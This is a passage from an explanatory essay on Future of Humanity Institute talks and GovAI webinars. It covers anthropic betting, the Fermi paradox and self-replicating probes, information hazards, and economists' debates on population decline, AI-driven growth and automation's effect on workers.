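The total-minded Beauty bets like a thirder and the average-minded one like a halfer, although they agree on every fact about the experiment. The average-minded Beauty's bet also depends on whom she includes in the average. If she also includes ten bystanders, who win nothing, the most she will pay rises from 50p to about 65p.

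Many philosophers would object that betting does reveal the right probability, and that it favours the thirders. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) supports them up to a point. It considers bets whose payoffs are added together, and people who follow causal decision theory. Such a person counts only what her choice itself brings about, and ignores that Beauty's other self will choose the same way. Under those conditions a thirder always maximises her expected total, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. A halfer of this kind would refuse the coupon at 60p and miss an expected gain of 10p.

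Armstrong replies that adding up the payoffs already assumes that Beauty values the total. Paying up to 2/3 doesn't prove that she is a thirder either, because a halfer who accounts for buying twice on tails arrives at the same price. The reply works against the claim that betting settles the probability, but it doesn't establish how likely heads is. It is also natural for an ordinary gambler to value the total. The average is more plausible in a variant where the coin determines whether the experimenters create one person or two, since each person may care little about what the other wins.

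Armstrong applies the same method to the doomsday argument, which is that humanity will probably end fairly soon, given the number of people born so far. The reasoning is that people alive today would be surprisingly early if trillions more were still to come, but typical if the end were near. He concludes that this gives nobody a reason to fear extinction more than ordinary evidence warrants.

### Probes, Dyson spheres and the silent sky

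Armstrong almost certainly gave the talk "von Neumann probes, Dyson spheres, exploratory engineering and the Fermi paradox", though its title doesn't name the speaker. *Stanford talk*, a forum post about research the poster did "with Dr. Anders Sandberg", links to a popular talk on these subjects from the previous year, and a reply treats that talk as the poster's own. The research became Armstrong and Sandberg's paper *Eternity in six hours* (2013).

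The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. Armstrong and Sandberg asked how hard it would be for a civilisation to send probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. They used exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task.

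Their plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and turn the material into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors beam energy back, which speeds up the mining. Even if each batch of collectors takes five years to make and put in place, the machines dismantle the planet in about 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four. The result is a Dyson sphere, in this case a swarm of separate collectors that captures much of the Sun's light.

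The swarm then powers electromagnetic launchers that fire the probes. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from raw material at its destination. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the replicator would weigh 30 grams, reasoning that an acorn of about one gram can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. Most of a probe's launch mass is the rocket that slows it down on arrival.

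| Braking rocket | Speed, relative to light | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Energy for all launches | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours |

The paper's title comes from the six hours in the fusion case. The times allow for collectors that are one-third efficient and launchers that waste half the energy. If the replicator had to weigh 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale.

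Armstrong and Sandberg considered their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most fragile. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of dust can destroy a probe. They calculated that it would take about 31 launches to get one probe through to the farthest galaxies, and they allowed for 40. But the number of launches needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as many dangerous particles, the same formula gives more than 700 trillion launches per galaxy.

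If humans could do this, older civilisations could have done it already. At half the speed of light, probes from about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99% of the speed of light, with a start five billion years ago, probes from 388 million galaxies could have arrived. Any explanation for why we see no sign of aliens therefore has to cover millions of galaxies. It isn't enough for most aliens to prefer staying at home, because one ambitious group could launch the probes, and a government might send its own first to stop such a group from escaping. It also isn't enough for most civilisations to destroy themselves, because a few survivors could spread across many galaxies.

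Five years later, Sandberg and his FHI colleagues Drexler and Ord published a very different answer in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They argued that the puzzle comes largely from a mistake in handling uncertainty. Estimates of the number of civilisations usually rely on the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins and how long a civilisation stays detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it.

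A simplified example in the paper has nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation at each star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of there being none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But drawing each factor at random from its range produces an empty galaxy 21% of the time. The average is still 100, but combinations of high values account for much of it, and a few low values can easily leave a galaxy empty.

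The real uncertainty is far greater, above all about how easily life begins. Sandberg and his co-authors let the rate vary over about 200 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how improbable the necessary chemistry is. Before accounting for the fact that we have seen no sign of other civilisations, they put the chance that humanity is alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Accounting for it raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6%, and the second to between 39% and 85%. The highest figures assume that any other civilisation in the galaxy would have spread across it by now, through the kind of expansion that Armstrong and Sandberg described.

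This largely removes the extra puzzle from the 2013 paper. Adding 388 million galaxies multiplies the places where life could have started by less than a billion (nine orders of magnitude), which is small compared with an uncertainty of 200 orders of magnitude. The figure of 200 is a judgement, and someone who thinks life starts readily on any wet, rocky planet will reject it. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on that number. When Sandberg and colleagues randomly recombined other scientists' published guesses for each factor, they still found a 30% chance that the galaxy has no other civilisation.

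Their result also weakens one reason for pessimism about humanity's future. The absence of any sign of alien civilisations should mostly change people's estimates of how often life begins, because that is what they were least sure of, and should only slightly change their estimates of how long civilisations last. Bostrom's worry about finding life on Mars still makes sense, though, because such a discovery would remove most of the uncertainty about how easily life begins.

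### The Big Picture Thinking lectures

FHI covered many of these subjects in eight weekly lectures from 14 October to 2 December 2015 (Oxford Martin School, *Future of Humanity Institute seminar series, 'Big Picture Thinking'*, 2015). Owen Cotton-Barratt hosted them at FHI's offices. FHI invited researchers from any discipline and required no background knowledge, but wanted to reach open research questions quickly and hear what the audience could contribute. Each session had about 40 minutes of talk and 20 of discussion.

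| Lecture | Speaker | Main question | Length on the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big picture thinking | Cotton-Barratt | What are the big questions, and how can anyone make progress on them? | Absent |
| Grand futures | Toby Ord | What could a spacefaring civilisation achieve? | Absent |
| Existential risk | Cotton-Barratt | What could end humanity or limit its potential? | 75 min |
| Responding to existential risk | Cotton-Barratt | What could society do today? | 59 min |
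| Superintelligence | Andrew Critch | Could people create minds much smarter than their own? | 58 min |
| Observer effects | Anders Sandberg | Does the fact that we exist tell us anything about extinction or alien life? | 54 min |
| Great unknowns | Cotton-Barratt | Should tiny chances of enormous payoffs guide our actions? | 37 min |
| Differential progress and information hazards | Cotton-Barratt | Which kinds of progress should come first, and when is it better not to share information? | 61 min |

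The Future of Humanity Institute had promised to put recordings in a YouTube playlist, so the six matching lectures on FHIOxford are almost certainly from this series. According to the schedule, Cotton-Barratt gave four of the six, although only three of the video titles include his name.

The last lecture started from the idea that the direction of progress probably matters more for humanity's long-term future than its speed. In 2002, Bostrom had made a similar proposal, called differential technological development, to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Suppose engineered viruses become easy to make in 2040 and a reliable defence arrives in 2045. Speeding up all research by two years would only make the five dangerous years come earlier, while speeding up just the defence by five years would eliminate them. It is hard to know which research is protective, since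 a study of how a virus might mutate could help both vaccine makers and attackers.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. In 2011 two research teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked them to leave out the details, then in 2012 supported publishing revised papers. Publication can help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain, and secrecy may achieve little if other scientists are about to make the same discovery, but published methods cannot be taken back.

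Leaving the decision to individual scientists creates another problem. Suppose ten teams know the same dangerous fact, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. FHI researchers called this the unilateralist's curse, and Armstrong wrote a technical report on it in 2012. The researchers suggested that people in this position should consult one another, or hold back when others with the same information have chosen to stay silent.

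## Webinars on AI policy and economics

By 2017 FHI thought that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to put it into practice. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined that year to start FHI's AI governance programme, GovAI, which grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021. Sandberg, who gives only FHI's side, says it left to escape the Philosophy Faculty's bureaucracy. He recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The hiring freeze of 2020 was probably a bigger problem for a team that wanted to keep growing.

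GovAI started its webinars early in the pandemic with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, who moderated most of the economics events. The transcript of the first webinar, *Daron Acemoğlu, Diane Coyle, and Joseph Stiglitz on COVID-19*, has no date, but Stiglitz puts American unemployment at 20%, which suggests spring 2020. Dafoe told viewers that AI might change society as much as electricity had, or be something more radical. The events ran live on Zoom or Crowdcast, and viewers typed in questions and voted for the ones they wanted answered.

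Judging by the Future of Humanity Institute's video list, the series has nine recordings, which last about 12 hours in total. Four of the dates below come from Oxford's events calendar, and the others are estimates.

| Subject | Speakers | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and the economics of AI | Daron Acemoğlu, Diane Coyle, Joseph Stiglitz | Spring 2020 | 75 min |
| Democratic capitalism | Carles Boix, Tim Besley | Mid-2020 | 78 min |
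| Long-run economic growth | Ben Jones, Chad Jones | 7 October 2020 | 80 min |
| Censorship and AI | Margaret Roberts, Jeffrey Ding | Winter 2020–21 | 54 min |
| Facebook's Oversight Board | Noah Feldman, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Gillian Hadfield | Winter 2020–21 | 80 min |
| The work of the future | David Autor, Katya Klinova, Ioana Marinescu | Winter 2020–21 | 89 min |
| Digital democracy in Taiwan | Audrey Tang, Hélène Landemore | 9 March 2021 | 108 min |
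| AI and inequality | Joseph Stiglitz, Anton Korinek | 3 May 2021 | 82 min |
| Redesigning AI for shared prosperity | Stephanie Bell, Katya Klinova | 21 June 2021 | 81 min |

GovAI now has its own website, with pages for at least seven of the nine events and full transcripts of most of those.

Several of the webinars were about politics. Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, discussed vTaiwan, an online process that uses machine learning to help large groups find points of agreement. According to *Governance of AI Seminar Series*, from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, vTaiwan had covered more than 30 issues and led to government action on some of them, including Uber. Feldman, a law professor, helped design Facebook's Oversight Board, an independent body that makes binding decisions about what users may post. He also sketches a review board for the AI industry in GovAI's *Noah Feldman, Sophie-Charlotte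 Fischer, and Gillian Hadfield*. Roberts and Ding's discussion of censorship has no transcript, but Roberts had studied the subject with Eddie Yang. Their paper "Censorship of Online Encyclopedias" (2021) found that language software trained on Baidu's censored encyclopedia associated democracy with more negative words than software trained on Chinese Wikipedia did.

### Chad Jones and the empty planet

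The growth webinar's title included the question of whether the future holds an "Artificial Intelligence Explosion or an Empty Planet". OxTalks' *GovAI Webinar* (2020) lists Ben Jones and Chad Jones as speakers, and Rachael Ngai of the London School of Economics and Philip Trammell of Oxford as discussants. GovAI's transcript is titled *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*.

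Chad (Charles) Jones, an economist at Stanford, started from birth rates. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. Women were then having about 1.8 children each in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 or 1.4 in Japan, Italy and Spain, while the rate in India had fallen from around six to about 2.5. Jones had assumed that the world's population would settle at eight or ten billion, but now thought it might shrink indefinitely.

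This matters for growth because of an unusual property of ideas. Only one person can eat an apple, but a billion people can use the same theorem at once, so a new idea can raise everyone's income. Ideas come from people, and a larger population produces more of them. Let A be the stock of knowledge and N the population, both set to 1 today, and assume that a constant share of people do research. Then

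`growth rate of A = g × N × A^(−β)`

where g is today's growth rate and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, doubling the stock of knowledge makes each person's contribution to its growth rate eight times smaller. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, estimated a value of about 3 for the American economy.

If the population grows at a steady rate *n*, the growth of knowledge settles at *n*/β, so living standards keep rising. Now suppose that the population shrinks at rate η instead. N becomes e^(−ηt), and solving the equation gives

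`A(t) = [1 + (βg/η)(1 − e^(−ηt))]^(1/β)`

As time passes, e^(−ηt) approaches zero and knowledge levels off at (1 + βg/η)^(1/β). With g = 2%, η = 1% and β = 3, the limit is the cube root of 7, or about 1.9 times today's knowledge.

| Years from now | Population, shrinking 1% a year | Knowledge | Knowledge with a constant population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% of today's | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.69 | 1.91 |
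| 200 | 14% | 1.84 | 2.35 |
| Eventually | Approaches zero | 1.91 | No limit |

The shrinking population does only as much research in its entire future as a constant population does in 100 years, which is why 1.91 appears twice. If ideas never get harder to find, the limit still exists but rises to about 7.4 times today's knowledge. The webinar notice described "continuously declining living standards", but in Jones's model they stop rising rather than fall.

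Jones also argued that governments could act too late. Parents don't consider that their child might invent something useful to everyone, so a government might reasonably encourage larger families. But as the population shrinks, the stock of knowledge per person keeps growing, and one more inventor adds proportionally less to it. After a long enough delay, even a government that would once have chosen a growing population may no longer find raising more children worthwhile. Trammell called this an important and novel insight because it identified a choice that could be irreversible.

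Ngai doubted that childcare subsidies and maternity leave would raise birth rates enough. She said that women around the world did about three times as much housework and childcare as men, and that many had to choose between children and a career. Jones called his result a study of one force, not a prediction. The result depends on people being necessary for research, which AI might change.

### Automating research

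Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, presented a paper he had written with Chad Jones and Philippe Aghion on how AI could affect economic growth. They treated AI as the latest form of automation, in which machines take over tasks from people one at a time.

If machines could do all the research, a shrinking population would no longer limit knowledge. If the number of machine researchers grew by 15% a year, then in Chad Jones's equation, with β still at 3, knowledge would eventually grow by 15%/3, or 5% a year. This is much faster than today, but the growth would be steady rather than explosive.

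An explosion requires progress to speed up further progress. This can happen if each discovery makes the next one easier. If knowledge initially grows at 2% a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to the square root of the stock of knowledge, then knowledge becomes infinite after 100 years. Nobody expects literal infinity, but the calculation shows how different this is from ordinary exponential growth. Progress can also feed back through production. If machines make all goods, including more machines, then better technology raises output, the extra output is invested in more machines, and growth accelerates.

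Ben Jones listed several obstacles:

- People may remain necessary for some tasks. Full automation is what removes the limit in these models, and 95% automation may not be enough.
- The best ideas may already be taken. Jones compared AI to better fishermen at a pond that is running out of fish.
- Progress may depend on the slowest step. If a project needs five months of computing and five months of laboratory work, infinitely fast computers would only cut its length in half.
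- Physical laws set limits too. Jones thought that some technologies were already close to the maximum possible energy efficiency.

He supported the third point with economic history. Machines made farming vastly more productive, but food prices fell and farming became a smaller part of the economy. Spending shifted to services such as health and education, where productivity is hard to raise. Computers had also improved exponentially for decades without visibly accelerating economic growth. This is good evidence that progress in one area isn't enough, but weaker evidence about a technology that could work in every area at once, including on the remaining bottlenecks.

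Trammell thought an AI growth explosion was "not inevitable, but not implausible". Ngai was more doubtful that AI could replace human researchers in time. She pointed out that activity-recognition software correctly identified people drinking coffee in videos less than 10% of the time, an example that soon became outdated. A later review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), came close to Trammell's view, concluding that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted because of open questions about regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) still used the paper with Aghion as a starting point, and had added work on how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk.

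AI research is the most important test case, because AI that improves AI could create the feedback loop. There is now direct evidence of AI doing this on a small scale. "AlphaEvolve" (2025), by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an AI system that writes and tests programs. The system sped up one of the core calculations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, but this shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, because most of the training time went on other things. Ben Jones's slowest-step argument predicts this pattern. But a system that can work on every step could make many such gains.

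Experiments with programmers have had mixed results. In "Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, randomly allowed or banned AI tools on 246 tasks. The 16 developers took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first study seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included a small slowdown. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers refused to do certain tasks without AI, so the comparison left those tasks out.

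AI research requires computing power for experiments as well as programming. "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, used data from four AI companies to estimate whether more research labour can make up for limited computing power. One version of their model found that it can, but another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, found that it can't. If the second version is right, millions of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers. The evidence supports some acceleration, and AI agents have become much more capable since these studies collected their data. But the evidence doesn't settle whether the feedback is strong enough for an intelligence explosion.

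### Who gains from AI at work

Faster economic growth could still leave many workers worse off. The economists in GovAI's webinars agreed that neither AI's design nor its effect on wages is inevitable, but they gave different reasons for AI's current direction.

Acemoğlu, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spoke about the kind of technology firms choose. For four decades after the Second World War, he said, automation took tasks away from American workers about as fast as other innovations created new ones. Since the late 1980s, automation had displaced workers 30–40% faster, and new tasks had been created 30–40% more slowly. Workers' share of national income fell by almost ten percentage points in the 15 or so years after 2000. Acemoğlu and his co-author Pascual Restrepo attribute this mainly to automation, although monopolies and employers' power over wages also played a part.

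Acemoğlu thinks one cause is that America taxes labour much more heavily than software and equipment. If a worker earns $20 an hour and costs the employer another $5 in tax, the firm saves $3 an hour by switching to an untaxed machine that does the same job for $22, even though the machine uses $2 more of the economy's resources. Automation of this kind displaces people without making the country richer. The pandemic made machines even more attractive to firms because they don't get infected.

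Stiglitz, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2001, put more weight on laws and bargaining power. In GovAI's *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*, recorded a year after the first webinar, he points out that rich countries have access to much the same technology but have very different levels of inequality. He blames weak unions, monopolies and rules that let chief executives set their own pay. He also thinks that low interest rates make machines cheap to finance, which encourages firms to replace workers with them. The comparison between countries is good evidence that policy matters, but it can't show that policy would still be enough if AI could do almost every job.

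Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, was more concerned about the companies that control AI and data. She wanted stronger competition policy, rules requiring large companies to share some data, and better training in the skills that AI requires. She also warned against handing policy decisions to machine learning, because an algorithm needs a precise goal and governments often reach agreement by leaving their goals vague.

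The main disagreement in the first webinar was over redistribution. Stiglitz argued that AI makes society richer, so taxes could in principle leave everyone better off. He later said that a billionaire who kept $16 billion instead of $160 billion would probably work just as hard. Acemoğlu replied that automation doesn't always raise productivity, and that no society had a great record of creating shared prosperity mainly through redistribution. He wanted technology and labour institutions that produce fairer wages in the first place. Stiglitz agreed with this aim and suggested putting workers on company boards. Both wanted governments to steer innovation towards tools that make people more productive.

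Bell and Klinova, of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, wanted companies to start steering AI themselves. In GovAI's *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, they propose "shared prosperity targets", measurable commitments to increase the number of good jobs across the economy. They based the idea on corporate carbon emissions targets. The targets would cover the number of jobs, their pay and quality, and who gets them. Workers would help define a good job and design the technology, because they know what their work involves. Klinova showed a photograph of self-service kiosks in a South African fast-food restaurant. Once a company had developed them for California, it could install them cheaply anywhere, even in a country with 29% unemployment.

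Nobody can easily tell in advance whether a product will help or replace workers. Scheduling software might cut jobs at the shop that buys it but also lower its prices, leaving customers with more money to spend elsewhere. Robert Seamans of New York University, the discussant, cited a 2018 study by David Autor and Anna Salomons in which productivity gains directly reduced employment but raised it overall once such effects were included. Klinova agreed that measurement was the hardest problem.

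Seamans was hopeful that firms would sign up, because about 60% of the AI start-ups he and his colleagues had surveyed said they had adopted ethical principles. But adopting principles is easier than adopting a jobs target, which might require a company to give up a profitable product. He suggested that governments could buy only from firms that adopt the targets, which would give companies a stronger reason to sign up.

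The speakers also disagreed about taxing robots. Stiglitz saw some logic in it, since a firm that replaces its workers doesn't pay for the unemployment it causes. Seamans and Bell thought a tax aimed at AI would distort firms' choices. Bell preferred to strengthen labour law and reduce the general tax advantage of equipment over labour. Acemoğlu's position on that tax advantage was similar.

Korinek asked both Stiglitz and the Partnership on AI's speakers what would happen if machines could eventually do every job. Klinova replied that people might one day need an income that doesn't depend on work. But no country had worked out how to provide one on the necessary scale, she said, so jobs had to last through the transition. Bell thought persuading some companies to accept slightly lower profits was more realistic than expecting governments to redistribute income on a large scale.

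Stiglitz opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, for the next 30 or 40 years. He said the move to clean energy would need so much labour that everyone who wanted a job could have one. When Korinek asked whether faster progress in AI would change his mind, Stiglitz said he still couldn't see a surplus of workers in that period. But if machines could build solar panels and power lines more cheaply than people, the work would get done without creating the jobs Stiglitz was relying on.
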